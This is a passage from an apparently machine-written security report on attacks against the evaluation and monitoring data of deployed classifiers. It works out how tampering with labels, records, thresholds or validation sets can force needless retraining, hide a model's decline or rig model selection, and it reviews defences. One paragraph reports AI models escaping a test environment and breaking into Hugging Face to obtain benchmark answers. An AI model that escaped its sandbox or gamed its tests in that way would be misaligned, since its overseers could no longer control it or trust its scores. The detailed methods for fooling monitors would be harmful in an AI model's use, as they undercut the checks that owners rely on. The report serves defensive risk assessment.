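The starting figures also show how an attack could affect only the score. Before any training, Qwen scored 56.48% on the unaltered tweet benchmark and 50.48% on the version in which 10% of the records were poisoned. The ordinary tweets in the two versions were not all the same, but the six-point drop is close to what we would expect if the model failed on nearly every poisoned record. A publisher who replaced the first version with the second could therefore make an unchanged model look degraded. An owner who responded by training on the new version would raise the score to 99.96% and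 install the backdoor.

Roesner and Kohno attacked self-modifying agents, although several of the vulnerabilities they first tried were poor candidates. With these agents, the publisher doesn't need a developer to train on the benchmark.

### What the attacker knows about the model's answers

Someone who knows which records the model gets right can do much more damage than someone else with the same write access, but the advantage is small in a false alarm attack, which lowers the model's score. Suppose the factory's classifier is right on 94% of records, and someone flips 100 labels at random, from good to defective or the reverse. About 94 correct answers then count as errors and about six errors count as correct, so the score drops by about 88 answers. An attacker who could see the predictions would flip labels only on records the classifier got right, lowering the score by 100.

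An attacker who wants to hide a classifier's errors by changing labels has to target the records that the classifier gets wrong. If drift has lowered its accuracy to 89%, flipping 100 labels at random would hide about 11 errors and create about 89 new ones, so the model would look worse than it is.

Staff can often read the model's predictions in a log. Labellers may see them too, if the labelling screen shows the model's suggestions to save time. An outsider who can submit images to the model can collect its predictions that way. Without that access, an outsider may train a substitute on similar data and hope that it makes similar mistakes. Bitton and colleagues surveyed eight security experts, who considered similar data easy to obtain and knowledge about a system easier to obtain than access to it.

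Rough knowledge of the model's weak points may be enough to falsify labels so that they match its errors. An inspector who has noticed that the classifier overlooks faint scratches can label parts with such scratches "good" without seeing the prediction for any of them. The inventory should therefore treat people who know the model's weak points much like people who can read its log.

### What risk assessments leave out

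A company's existing risk assessment for its machine learning systems may not cover attacks on checking data. Bitton and colleagues list access to validation data as a separate capability from access to training data and labels, and their experts rated it hard to obtain. But none of the 21 attack techniques they describe requires it, and because they assign severity scores to attacks, tampering with checking data gets no score. Access can also be easier to obtain than the experts' rating suggests, since an outside labeller has it from the first day of the contract.

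Their method contains the parts needed to fill the gap. It generates *attack graphs*, which show how an intruder could get from one machine or privilege to the next. The team added monitoring to these graphs, along with the dataset it uses, the machine and program that run it, and the retraining it can start. An owner could add a rule stating that anyone who can write to the monitoring dataset can also cause or prevent retraining.

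*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) includes a questionnaire for system owners who are not experts in attacks on machine learning. The owner answers its 33 questions for one potential attacker at a time, such as an employee or a customer. Question 12 covers how easily that person could alter training data, and question 13 how easily they could get wrong labels into the training set. Question 16 is headed "Performing Testing-Data Validation", but it covers screening inputs to the deployed system. Other questions cover how often the owner retrains the model and whether the owner evaluates it online. No question covers who can change stored test records, their labels or the scorer, so an owner could answer all 33 correctly and get a ranking of risks that leaves out changes to any of these. Considering one attacker at a time is still worth adopting. Reading the factory's inventory by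 person shows that the database administrator can alter images and predictions together, which is easy to miss when reading it row by row.

Other classifications define label tampering by its effect on training. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists "annotation or label tampering" among changes to training data, model weights or adapters (small add-ons to a model). The *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) places label flipping under poisoning, which it defines as corrupting training sets or models. Research on defences can also assume that the attack targets training data. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), for instance, relies on a "trusted validation set" to choose settings that limit the damage from poisoned training data. BIML, by contrast, treats evaluation as a component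 with its own risks.

### Known cases

No one appears to have publicly documented a case in which someone deliberately altered the checking data of a deployed model to force or prevent its retraining. Such attacks may be rare, or owners may not notice them. An owner who never compares the test set with an earlier copy is unlikely to detect a change. The website tianpan.co mentions several public benchmarks in which contributors had shaped the items to favour a particular model, but it does not name the benchmarks.

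The same essay opens with an anecdote about an unnamed team whose product passed every test while customer satisfaction fell by a point each quarter. During a routine audit, an intern found that one labeller, who had since left, had graded 11% of the test items and had been too lenient about the kind of failure the team was trying to fix. The essay attributes this to a gradual shift in the labeller's standards and does not suggest malice. The mechanism is plausible, but the story gives no name or data and has no second account to support it, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. If a labeller were lenient in the same way on purpose, it would be a concealment attack.

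The closest well-documented incident involved reading a benchmark's answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI models had escaped their test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to a benchmark called ExploitGym. A model that has the answers can get a high score on an unaltered test set, so the inventory should also record who can read the benchmark labels.

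## Making a stable model look degraded

The factory's classifier gets 1,880 of its 2,000 benchmark records right, and retraining starts when the count falls to 1,839 or fewer. An attacker can trigger retraining without touching the classifier by making correct answers look like errors, changing which records are in the benchmark, or raising the earlier score the factory compares against.

### How many records the attacker has to change

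| Tampering | Calculation | Records needed | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change labels on records the classifier gets right | 1,880 − 1,839 | 41 | 1,839 of 2,000, or 91.95% |
| Flip labels at random | 41 ÷ (0.94 − 0.06) = 46.6 | about 47 | about 91.9% |
| Add records that count as errors | 1,880 ÷ 0.92 − 2,000 = 43.5 | 44 | 1,880 of 2,044, or 91.98% |
| Delete records the classifier gets right | (1,880 − 1,840) ÷ 0.08 = 500, and one more | 501 | 1,379 of 1,499, or 91.99% |

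An attacker who can read the classifier's predictions needs to change the fewest labels. Each changed label on a record that the classifier gets right lowers the number of correct predictions by one, so 41 changes, about 2% of the set, are enough to make the model look degraded.

Without the predictions, the attacker has to flip labels at random, and each flip lowers the count by only 0.88 on average because some flips land on errors and raise it. With 47 flips, the attack works only if no more than three land on errors, which happens about 69% of the time. With 53 flips, about a dozen more than an attacker with the predictions would need, it works about 96% of the time.

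The 44 added records can all be genuine photographs with correct labels. If they show parts that the classifier gets wrong, they lower the score just as well as false records would, and a reviewer who inspected every record would find nothing to correct. The attack misleads people into believing that the set still has the same mix of easy and hard parts.

Deletion takes far more records because each deleted record reduces the total as well as the number of correct answers. The 120 errors stay, so the set has to shrink below 1,500 records before they exceed 8% of it. Anyone who counted the files would notice that a quarter of them were missing.

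Some alarms go off when the score falls more than two points below a stored earlier score, rather than below a fixed threshold. The attacker can then change the stored score from 1,880 to 1,921 (96.05%) without altering any records. This raises the limit to 94.05%, or 1,881 records, and the unchanged classifier, still at 1,880, falls one short. The shift is again 41 records, but it takes only one spreadsheet edit. If the software recalculates the earlier score from stored records each time, the attacker has to relabel 41 of the 120 errors and needs to know which records are errors.

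These numbers are exact for the benchmark set because it stays the same from check to check. In a fresh monitoring sample, the count before tampering varies by chance, with a standard error of 10 to 11 records, so 41 targeted changes succeed only about half the time. To be nearly certain of success, an attacker needs about 62. An attacker who can wait through several checks needs fewer. Changing 30 labels per check sets off the alarm about 16% of the time, so the chance of at least one alarm in twelve monthly checks is about 88%. The other scores that year would average 92.5%, which looks like the start of a real decline.

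### Why small groups need fewer changes

Suppose the factory also scores the classifier separately for each of 20 machines, with 100 records per machine, and retrains it if any score falls below the 92% threshold. If the classifier gets 94 records right for one machine, changing the labels on three of those records lowers that score to 91% and triggers retraining.

A 92% threshold for single machines would be useless even without an attacker. In a fresh sample of 100 records, a stable classifier scores below 92% about one time in seven, so with 20 machines, 96% of checks would raise an alarm for at least one of them. The factory would have to set a lower threshold for single machines. A threshold of 85% is nearly four standard errors below 94%, the same margin that the 92% threshold gives for the whole sample. The attacker would then need to change ten labels, still only a quarter of the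 41 needed for the whole sample.

The standard error of the count of correct answers, √(np(1 − p)), grows with the square root of the number of records, n, so a group one-twentieth the size needs between a fifth and a quarter as many false labels to produce an equally convincing drop. The attacker can also choose which group to target. If one machine happens to have 89 correct answers this month, changing five labels is enough.

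### What a needless retraining costs

MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity*, technique AML.T0031 in the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes attackers who degrade a model with adversarial inputs so that its owners lose confidence in it. The owners then waste time and money trying to repair the system and doing its work by hand. A false alarm attack can have the same result even though the model has not degraded. The entry mentions only adversarial inputs, so a company searching the catalogue for attacks on stored labels could miss it.

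How much money the owners waste depends on the price of retraining. *When to retrain a machine learning model* counts computing, energy, the experts who deploy and maintain the model, the collection and cleaning of data, and the added risk that comes with any new version. It combines them with the cost of errors as

C = eN(αR + ΣE_t), where α = c/(eN)

Here c is the cost of one retraining, e the cost of one error, N the number of cases per period, R the number of retrainings and E_t the error rate in period t. A false alarm adds one to R. If the new model is no better than the old one, the error rates stay the same and the owners lose c. For a factory that sorts 10,000 parts per period, with α at 0.1, c equals the cost of 1,000 wrongly sorted parts.

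In the same study's tests on electricity prices, the best possible schedule contained an average of 5.6 retrainings when α was 0.1 and none when it was 0.9. ADWIN, a common drift detector, has no setting for retraining cost and triggered an average of one retraining in both cases. If retraining is expensive, an owner who relies on such a detector wastes money even when nobody has tampered with the data.

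Researchers have measured mainly the computing cost of retraining. Katalay, Dimandja and Masakuna (2025), in *A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining*, compared retraining rules on seven datasets, including images of manufactured parts. A model that was never retrained cost 54.8 units to run in the cloud (the paper does not name the currency), and one retrained three times on a fixed schedule cost 160.6, so each retraining added about 35. Their own rule, which retrained 1.4 times on average, reached the same 75% accuracy at a cost of 108.1. The researchers acknowledge that false positives could still cause needless retraining.

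An attacker who doubled the energy used to retrain a small model would add very little to its owners' computing bill. In *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025) measured the energy used by models that predict failures of hard drives and computing jobs. The most demanding one, retrained every day, would use about 11.1 million joules a year, or 3 kilowatt-hours.

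People's time is a larger expense in such cases, but these measurements don't include it. If a retraining needs 5,000 new labels and an inspector takes a minute for each, labelling alone takes 83 hours. Investigating first usually takes less time. After the attack with 41 false labels, 161 records count as errors, and re-inspecting all of them at five minutes each takes about 13 hours and exposes the false labels. These figures are illustrative. It is safe to say that a false alarm wastes labelling and review time, but none of these studies recorded how much.

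The best evidence on retraining a model that doesn't need it comes from *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026), which replayed 13 data streams under different rules. On Poker, a stream with no documented drift, a model retrained on a schedule was retrained 379 times and made the same number of correct predictions as a model that was never retrained. The waste equals 379 errors if each retraining counts as one error, and 37,900 if each counts as 100.

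But the same experiments show that frequent retraining can be sensible. When each retraining was counted as equivalent to one error, the rules that retrained most readily had the best or joint best net result on all 13 streams. The team's more cautious rule, which could also alert a person or go back to the old model, clearly beat all three alternatives (scheduled retraining, retraining at every drift alarm and doing nothing) on only four streams, and only when the number of errors assigned to each retraining fell within a certain range. On one of those streams, the range was 41 to 1,013 errors. A false alarm does little direct harm to an owner who can retrain for almost nothing, but much more to a manufacturer that spends weeks revalidating each new version.

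### When the new model is worse

A false alarm can also lead to a good model being replaced with a worse one. In *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, Vaquet and Hinder (2026) measured the connection between drift detection and model quality on synthetic streams of 1,000 records, each with one abrupt change near the middle. They paired three types of continuously learning model with three drift detectors, and whenever the detector raised an alarm, they reset the model and it began learning again. With four types of stream, this gave 36 combinations.

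In 26 of them, streams with more false alarms had significantly higher error. Two showed the opposite, and the other eight showed no significant connection. The damage was clearer when the real change was mild, presumably because the model then discarded what it had learned while most of it was still valid. The false alarms came from the detectors' own mistakes and nobody planted them, so the result is a correlation. A factory that retrains on its full archive and tests the new version before release should also lose less than one whose model starts from nothing.

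Studies of less drastic updates give weaker evidence of the same effect. In tests by Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues on Google's computing jobs, two oversensitive detectors triggered retraining so often that they used more energy than retraining every day, and one of them sometimes lowered AUROC by 1%. In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, Valli and Ji (2026) trained a program to decide when to update a model that predicts flight delays. When they rewarded the program for accuracy, it made about 169 updates and the model reached an F1 score, which penalizes both missed delays and false warnings, of 0.18. When they rewarded it for F1, it made about eight updates and the model reached 0.23. These results are weak evidence of how much harm the extra updates did, because the two versions also had different goals and the underlying model was hardly better than guessing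 in the main comparison.

### Retraining on data that the attacker can reach

An automatic retraining job may train the new model on the same labels used to check the old one. The 41 false labels could then harm the new classifier as well, because it learns from them. Whether 41 bad labels in 2,000 would matter depends on the model, how much other data it trains on, and whether the bad labels follow a pattern. In the malware tests described earlier, a share of under 3% was enough to weaken detection.

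A false alarm also lets the attacker influence when the model is retrained. An attacker who has planted poisoned records in a training archive normally has to wait until the owners next use it, and they may clean it first. A false alarm can make them use it right away. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), on monitoring systems that detect fraud, warns that when correct labels arrive late, poisoned data may enter a retraining batch before anyone discovers them. This warning is based on reasoning about how such systems work, and the passage gives no measured case. Attacks on drift detectors can similarly force a continuously learning model to adapt, without any false labels.

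Sadeghian and colleagues come closest to testing this. They expected retraining on corrupted data to be especially harmful, and added subtly corrupted inputs to a stream of flight records. The corruption raised the error by 4.1 points, and a filter meant to stop it missed almost all of it. Yet the rules that simply retrained did better than the cautious rule, which could reject a bad new model and restore the old one. With each retraining counted as one error, retraining at every drift alarm came out 25,819 correct predictions ahead of the cautious rule. The cautious rule trained its new models on fewer records, which hurt it on this dataset. Only inputs were corrupted, so we can't tell from this test what falsified labels would do. The result suggests that owners should measure the harm from retraining on bad data before they give up frequent retraining to avoid it.

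### Healthy engines that look worn

In *ConfGuard*, the study of falsified engine readings mentioned earlier, a false alarm makes the owner pay for maintenance a healthy engine doesn't need. The history its monitor uses for comparison works much like a reference window.

The main tests used simulated data from 100 aircraft engines. A neural network uses sensor data from an engine's last 30 cycles of use to estimate how many cycles the engine has left, capped at 125. A fixed rule then uses the estimate and its margin of error to determine whether the engine gets immediate maintenance, an inspection or no action.

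The monitor relies on a physical fact: remaining life cannot rise, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. From the last 30 estimates that it accepted, the monitor calculates the lowest value it should expect now,

A = median(f_i − j_i)

where f_i is an accepted estimate and j_i its age in cycles. If the new estimate is below A by more than a set tolerance, the monitor rejects it, keeps it out of the history and passes the decision to a person. A similar test catches estimates that rise. Without any attack, the monitor sent 2.7% of cases to a person.

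The researchers first applied one fixed disturbance to the sensor readings from the moment each engine began to wear. A simpler monitor that checked only whether the estimate lay within a fixed physical range never stopped the attack, and the false alarm succeeded in every healthy period. With the history check, the false alarm succeeded in 14.2% of healthy periods, and the monitor alerted a person on every attacked engine before the first harmful decision.

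An attacker who lowered the estimates in small steps still reached a rate of 0.638, because each accepted step enters the history and pulls the median down, so a lower estimate can be accepted next. This rate is an upper limit, because the simulated attacker could choose any estimate that altered readings might produce and could plan again at every step. A shorter history was easier to shift, and the rate was 0.868 when the history held only the last five estimates.

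The team also tried updating the reference only when a person inspected the engine. With an inspection every 25 cycles, the patient attacker's success fell to 0.480. With one every 50 cycles, it was 0.655, slightly higher than with the rolling history, because the reference became too old to reflect the engine's real wear. A rolling reference window in the parts factory would have the same weakness if someone could falsify a little of each week's data. Replacing it with a fixed window would help only while that window still resembled normal production.

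An attacker can also use the defence to waste staff time. Someone who doesn't care what maintenance decisions are made can make the readings look so suspicious that the monitor passes them to a person. In the test, this happened for 96.1% of decisions. If half an hour of a maintenance planner's time costs $45, as assumed, the cost averages about $43 per decision. The attack is conspicuous, but the researchers offer no defence against it.

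### When staff stop believing the alarm

People who receive many false alarms begin to ignore them, which is called *alarm fatigue*. The best evidence comes from hospitals. *Veritas-RPM* (2026) cites studies in which the share of patient-monitoring alerts that required no action often exceeded 70%, and in which high numbers of alarms led staff to override more of them, respond later and trust the system less. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) gives override rates of 49% to 96% for drug safety warnings. A doctor may override a warning because it is wrong, so an override doesn't prove fatigue.

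*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes a similar case, in which data reviewers received thousands of statistical alerts a day, gave up on them and went back to inspecting the data by hand. On a day with nothing interesting, they could not tell whether nothing notable had happened in public health or somebody had set the thresholds badly.

Machine learning monitors can produce many false alarms even without an attacker. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five detectors for 30 simulated days on census data that did not drift. The population stability index, a widely used comparison of histograms, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 29 days with batches of 100, and on an average of 1.6 days with batches of 200. With 300 or more records, false alarms practically disappeared. Singh writes that engineers who get too many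 alerts ignore or disable them, but the experiment did not test this. The paper also reports that a stricter threshold greatly reduced false alarms, but its detailed results list the same counts with and without the stricter threshold, so it is poor evidence for that remedy.

Some teams accept a steady number of false alarms. *DriftGuard* (2026), a supply chain forecasting system, has a false positive rate of 3.2%, which causes about one unnecessary retraining a month. Its designers accept this because missing real drift would cost more. That is reasonable, but an attacker could cause an extra false alarm every few months without anyone finding the number unusual.

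A factory that checks its classifier once a month is unlikely to suffer from alarm fatigue the way a hospital ward does. It is more likely that a manager, after three costly retrainings that brought no improvement, would decide the alarm is too sensitive and formally lower the minimum accuracy from 92% to 88%. None of these studies observed staff doing this after an attack, so this step too rests on argument alone. The lower minimum would make another false alarm harder to cause, because an attacker would need to change 121 labels in the benchmark set instead of 41. But if drift later lowered the classifier's accuracy to 89%, the classifier would still pass about 93% of checks on fresh samples, even if nobody altered another record.

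## Making a degraded model look stable

Suppose drift has lowered the accuracy of the factory's classifier to 89%. It gets 1,780 of 2,000 recent records right and needs 1,840 to pass the check. An attacker who wants to keep it in use has to get 60 more answers scored as correct.

| Tampering | Calculation | Records needed | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change labels on records the classifier gets wrong | 1,840 − 1,780 | 60 | 1,840 of 2,000, or 92.00% |
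| Swap records it gets wrong for easy ones | 1,840 − 1,780 | 60 | 1,840 of 2,000, or 92.00% |
| Delete records it gets wrong | 2,000 − 1,780 ÷ 0.92 = 65.2 | 66 | 1,780 of 1,934, or 92.04% |
| Add easy records | 60 ÷ 0.08 | 750 | 2,530 of 2,750, or 92.00% |
| Swap recent records for some from before the drift | 60 ÷ (0.94 − 0.89) | about 1,200 | about 92% |

The 60 false labels hide just over a quarter of the 220 errors. The other 160 can remain visible because nobody expects a perfect score. A score of exactly 92% might still make a careful engineer curious, and an attacker who wanted the usual 94% would have to change 100 labels instead of 60.

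Deleting records took 501 deletions in the false alarm attack but takes only 66 here, because errors are rare and each one weighs heavily in the score. Adding records now takes the most changes, at 750. Each easy record adds one correct answer but also raises the number needed to pass by 0.92, so it reduces the shortfall by only 0.08. Anyone who counts the files would notice the additions, whereas a swap leaves the total at 2,000.

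The older records in the last row can all be genuine and correctly labelled. The attacker doesn't need to know what the classifier predicted for any of them, only roughly when the drift began. The records' dates would reveal the swap unless the attacker can change those too.

This kind of tampering is useful only on records that reflect current conditions. An unchanged classifier still gets its 1,880 records right on a benchmark set from before the drift, so its score there shows no decline to hide. If the factory plans to refresh that set with new images, someone who keeps postponing the refresh can hide the classifier's decline without altering a file.

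A small decline is the easiest to hide. At 91% accuracy, 20 false labels are enough, and each further percentage point of decline requires 20 more. The attacker also has to succeed at every check, whereas someone trying to cause a false alarm has to succeed only once. The number of correct answers varies from one fresh monitoring sample to the next, with a standard error of about 14. Someone who can see all the labels and predictions can count the shortfall and change exactly that many labels. A labeller who works through the records one at a time can't, and would need about 88 false labels for a 98% chance of passing a check. Even then, the chance of passing twelve monthly checks in a row is about 78%, and the labeller would have to falsify more than a thousand labels over the year.

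The harm also grows with time. If the factory sorts 10,000 parts a month in the same mix as the sample, the fall in accuracy from 94% to 89% means 500 more wrongly sorted parts every month. If retraining costs as much as 1,000 wrongly sorted parts, as assumed earlier, two months of concealment cost as much as one needless retraining.

### Random changes cannot hide a decline

An attacker who knows nothing about the classifier's answers can cause a false alarm by flipping about 50 labels at random. The same method cannot conceal a decline, because most random flips land on records that the classifier gets right. If p is the true accuracy of a two-class model and q the share of labels flipped, the average score afterwards is

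p − q(2p − 1)

The term in brackets is positive whenever the model is right more than half the time, so random flips lower its score on average. If p is 0.89, flipping a tenth of the labels lowers the average score to 81.2%.

An attacker who flips labels at random is also very unlikely to succeed by luck. The best chance comes with about 70 flips, but at least 65 of them would have to land on errors, and on average only about eight would. With more than two classes, random changes do even less to hide errors, because the new label seldom matches the model's wrong answer. They lower the score of any model that does better than guessing among equally likely classes.

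Partial knowledge can be enough, but how much an attacker needs depends on the method. Let r be the share of the chosen records that the classifier really gets wrong. Then the attacker has to change

60 ÷ (2r − 1) labels, or delete 60 ÷ (r − 0.08) records

If three in four guesses are right, 120 false labels are enough. If half or fewer are right, changing labels leaves the score unchanged or lowers it. Deletion works with much less accurate guesses. Suppose an inspector knows that the classifier gets 30% of parts with faint scratches wrong. Relabelling these parts at random would lower the score, but deleting 273 of them would raise it to 92%.

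An engineer could make a degraded image classifier look stable without deleting any files, by adding a rule to the sampling script that leaves out blurred or badly lit images. The rule would look like ordinary data cleaning, but if poor lighting made the classifier worse, it would also remove many of the classifier's errors from the sample. An engineer might also add such a rule in good faith, so owners should ask what share of recent production data a sample leaves out and how the classifier performs on that share.

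Unlike the other attacks, changing the check's settings requires no knowledge of individual records. For example, if the alarm goes off when the score falls more than two percentage points below the release score, an attacker can change the stored release score from 94% to 91% so that the classifier passes at 89%.

### Images altered to be easy

Anyone who compares an image with its label can spot a false label. An attacker can avoid this by using hypocritical examples, the slightly altered inputs described earlier, because their labels stay correct.

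Tao and colleagues proposed a measure of how many errors an attacker can hide this way. The *hypocritical risk* on misclassified inputs, h, is the share of a model's errors that some change within the limit ε turns into correct answers. If an attacker alters every image that can be corrected, the score becomes

1 − (1 − h) × error rate

The factory's classifier has an error rate of 0.11, so its score reaches 92% when h is at least 0.273, which again corresponds to 60 of the 220 errors.

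In the experiments, h was often close to 1. The researchers used CIFAR-10 and three other collections of small images: CIFAR-100 (100 classes), SVHN (house numbers) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). They trained four types of neural network: a simple multilayer network, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10. They deliberately produced bad models by damaging the training data, for instance by replacing the images with noise or the labels with random ones.

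A ResNet-18 trained on good CIFAR-10 data had 94.4% accuracy on the original test images and 100% on the altered ones. Another, trained with 90% noisy labels, rose from 9.8%, about what guessing would give with ten classes, to 100%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a properly trained ResNet-18 rose from 64.0% to 100%.

An attacker doesn't need an elaborate search. On the well-trained CIFAR-10 model, changing all the pixels in a single step raised accuracy to 99.6%, hiding more than nine in ten errors. Results varied more for untrained networks. Accuracy rose from 8.6% to 99.6% for the simple multilayer network but reached only 40.6% for a WideResNet.

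Correct labels give no protection because the attacker alters the image itself. A reviewer who opens the file sees a scratched part labelled "defective" and approves it. Tao and colleagues point out that many developers collect images from the internet and then label them carefully, which corrects wrong labels but leaves altered pixels in place. They also imagine an attacker dressed as a road cleaner who alters a stop sign on a route where self-driving cars take their official test. This attack would be harder than the ones in the experiments, because the alteration would have to work from changing distances and in changing light.

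The attacker in these experiments had complete access to the model, as in the adversarial tests described earlier. In the factory, a machine learning engineer might have such access, but an outside labeller would not. An attacker with this access doesn't have to find the errors first, because the same kind of change also strengthens correct answers, so they can run the procedure on the whole set. But that would alter 2,000 files instead of 60, and a comparison with an older copy would show it at once.

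### What robust training can and cannot do

*Adversarial training* teaches a model with deliberately altered images so that small changes affect its answers less. Tao and colleagues tested whether this also makes errors harder to hide. They used two existing methods and one of their own. PGD-AT trains the model on images altered to cause errors. TRADES penalises the model when a small alteration changes its answer in any direction. Their own method, THRM, penalises it for changing its answer when the alteration favours the correct class. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

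| Training | True accuracy | Accuracy on altered images | Errors hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 100% | 100% |
| PGD-AT | 84.1% | 96.9% | 81% |
| TRADES | 81.1% | 95.2% | 75% |
| THRM, medium strength | 81.2% | 94.2% | 69% |
| THRM, highest strength | 73.7% | 85.9% | 46% |

Robust training reduced the share of errors that an attacker could hide, but it also created many more errors. At medium strength, a model trained with THRM had a true accuracy of 81% but would still have passed a 92% threshold on altered images. The strongest setting would have failed that test, but few owners would accept a 20-point loss of accuracy to make cheating harder.

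The researchers use an invented example to show why the two goals can conflict. Inputs lie along a line divided into narrow strips. In every other strip all the cases are positive, and in the strips between them only a quarter are. The most accurate classifier alternates between predicting "positive" and "negative" from one strip to the next, and is wrong on an eighth of cases. An attacker can correct all of those errors by shifting each misclassified input slightly, into a neighboring strip. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong on three eighths of cases, but no shift can correct its errors because its prediction never changes.

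As a fourth defence, the team adapted a type of network whose outputs can change only by a bounded amount when its inputs change slightly. They calculated a guarantee that no attack within the limit could hide nearly half of its errors, but against actual attacks it did worse than TRADES and THRM. Tao and colleagues conclude that the remaining risk is not negligible and that owners have to protect the data. That seems the right priority for someone running a factory check, since keeping attackers away from 2,000 files is much easier than retraining the classifier and accepting lower accuracy.

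### Tests on newer models

The best follow-up, *On the Vulnerability of Adversarially Trained Models Against Two-Faced Attacks* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2024), examines models that already had robust training, using a stricter check. For each stored image, the tester searches for a small alteration that causes an error. Only images that the model still gets right count towards its *robust accuracy*.

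An attacker who wants to falsify this score has to prepare each image so that it withstands the tester's alterations. If δ is the attacker's change and t the tester's, the attacker looks for

the δ that minimises [the largest error that any t can cause in f(x + δ + t)]

with both changes limited to ε. In practice, the procedure alternates between the two. It finds the most damaging t for the current δ, adjusts δ to counter it, and repeats.

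A ResNet-18 trained with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 had a true robust accuracy of 51.7%, but it scored 78.6% on ordinary hypocritical examples and 82.8% on the specially prepared images. Eight models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, had true scores between 46.9% and 68.6%, but scored between 81.7% and 90.2% on prepared images. The highest false score came from a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a series of patches, which went from 59.7% to 90.2%.

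Models that withstood ordinary attacks better tended to be easier to make look better than they were. Adversarial training with a larger limit, between 12/255 and 20/255 instead of the usual 8/255, reduced the effect but did not remove it. The attack was less of a threat for models without robust training, because their true robust accuracy was close to zero and the measured figure often stayed too low to deceive anyone. An owner who measures plain accuracy could still be deceived, since Tao and colleagues had already raised such models to 100% on that measure.

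Zhou and colleagues also tested what happens when the attacker has the wrong model, a question the earlier study left open. They prepared images on one network and used them to check another:

| Images prepared on | Robust accuracy of the ResNet-18 |
|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 51.7% |
| Simple multilayer network | 58.2% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 71.6% |
| VGG-16 | 73.6% |
| The ResNet-18 itself | 84.8% |

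So an attacker who trains a similar network can do much of the damage without access to the real one. But all the networks in this comparison had robust training. The prepared images probably carry over well because such networks respond to features people can also see, such as outlines, and the alterations strengthen those features. The images may carry over less well to ordinary classifiers like the factory's.

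Both studies used images of at most 64 by 64 pixels, and the bad models in the first study were bad because of their training data. Neither team tried to hide the decline of a model that had become worse through drift. The method needs only errors that a small change can correct, so there is no obvious reason why it should fail on such a model, but the success rate on large industrial photographs could be quite different.

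### Making the worse candidate win

A factory that retrains its model usually tests the new model against the old one before switching. An attacker can use this comparison to keep the degraded model in place even after an alarm has correctly flagged the problem.

Suppose the old classifier gets 1,780 of 2,000 validation records right and the new one gets 1,880. The attacker picks a record that the new classifier got right and the old one got wrong, and flips its label. Each flip takes one correct answer from the new classifier and gives one to the old, so the gap shrinks by two. After 51 flips, the old classifier leads by 1,831 to 1,829. Both look mediocre, and the owners might conclude that retraining doesn't help. The attacker needs to know only how both classifiers answered, not the correct answers. If the two classifiers were half a percentage point apart, six flips would reverse their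 order.

In *Moshi Moshi?*, Petrucci, Pajola and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of attack for larger groups of candidate models. Their victim trains many models with different settings and picks the one with the lowest loss on a validation set. The attacker can read and change the validation set and read the training data, but cannot tamper with the training, the scoring program or the selection rule.

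The attacker first chooses a *hijack metric*, m, which is the property the winning model should have. The researchers tried poor accuracy on new data (measured as a high loss on the original validation set), slow answers, high energy use, and a large number of active neurons, which usually goes with high energy use. They then trained a generator, a network that learns from real samples and produces new ones. Besides the usual goal of resembling the originals, the generator had to maximise

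H = (1/|C|) Σ α_c L_c, where α_c = (m_max − m_c) ÷ (m_max − m_min)

Here C is the set of candidates, and L_c is the loss of candidate c on the generated samples. The candidate with the highest m has α = 0, so raising its loss does not improve the generator's objective, which improves most when the loss rises for the candidate with the lowest m. Once the attacker adds the generated samples to the validation set, the attacker's preferred candidate should have the lowest loss and be selected.

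The team tested the attack on handwritten digits with 180 candidate models, on CIFAR-10 with 42, and on short spoken commands with 16. The values below compare the winning model with the one that would have won without the attack, when the attacker knew every candidate and replaced the whole validation set. A value of 1 means no change, and a value below 1 means the attack backfired.

| Property the attacker wanted to raise | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Spoken commands |
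|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the original data | 21.27 | 1.12 | 4.14 |
| Time per answer | 3.82 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Energy use | 1.24 | 1.01 | not measured |
| Active neurons | 6.29 | 1.03 | 0.63 |

The attack worked well on the digits task. It raised the loss on all three tasks, but mostly failed to make the other two run slower or use more energy. Petrucci and colleagues report an average success rate of 75.42%, but they count any increase in the chosen property as a success, even a 1% increase in energy use. Attackers who knew only the types of model and trained their own copies did about as well.

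The generator may contribute less to the digit results than it seems to. The same model won whichever property the attacker targeted. The generated images hardly resemble digits, and on such images a confident model makes confident mistakes and gets a very high loss, while a model that has learned little gives every digit about the same probability and gets a moderate loss. Random noise might therefore have favoured a similar model, and testing that would show how much the generator adds.

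The poor resemblance also makes the attack easy to spot. Anyone who opened a few of the files would see that something was wrong, and Petrucci and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. It arises because the generator's samples must both change the ranking and look real, and those that change the ranking a lot do not look real. The researchers tried replacing shares of the set from 10% upwards, and replacing all of it gave no clear advantage over replacing part. But even 10% of the factory's 2,000 records is 200 strange images, and 51 false labels would have the same effect less conspicuously.

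A company that rents out computing power and also runs model selection for its customers has a plausible motive, since it could earn more if a power-hungry model won. Datasets on public platforms often come already divided into training and validation sets, so an attacker who altered one popular validation set could influence many projects. *Model Selection Hijacking Adversarial Attack* (Pajola, Petrucci and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the study, gives the same ratios and leaves for later whether the attack still works under cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the validation set. Tampering with one fixed file would probably have less influence there.

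### When the scorer has learned to favour one model

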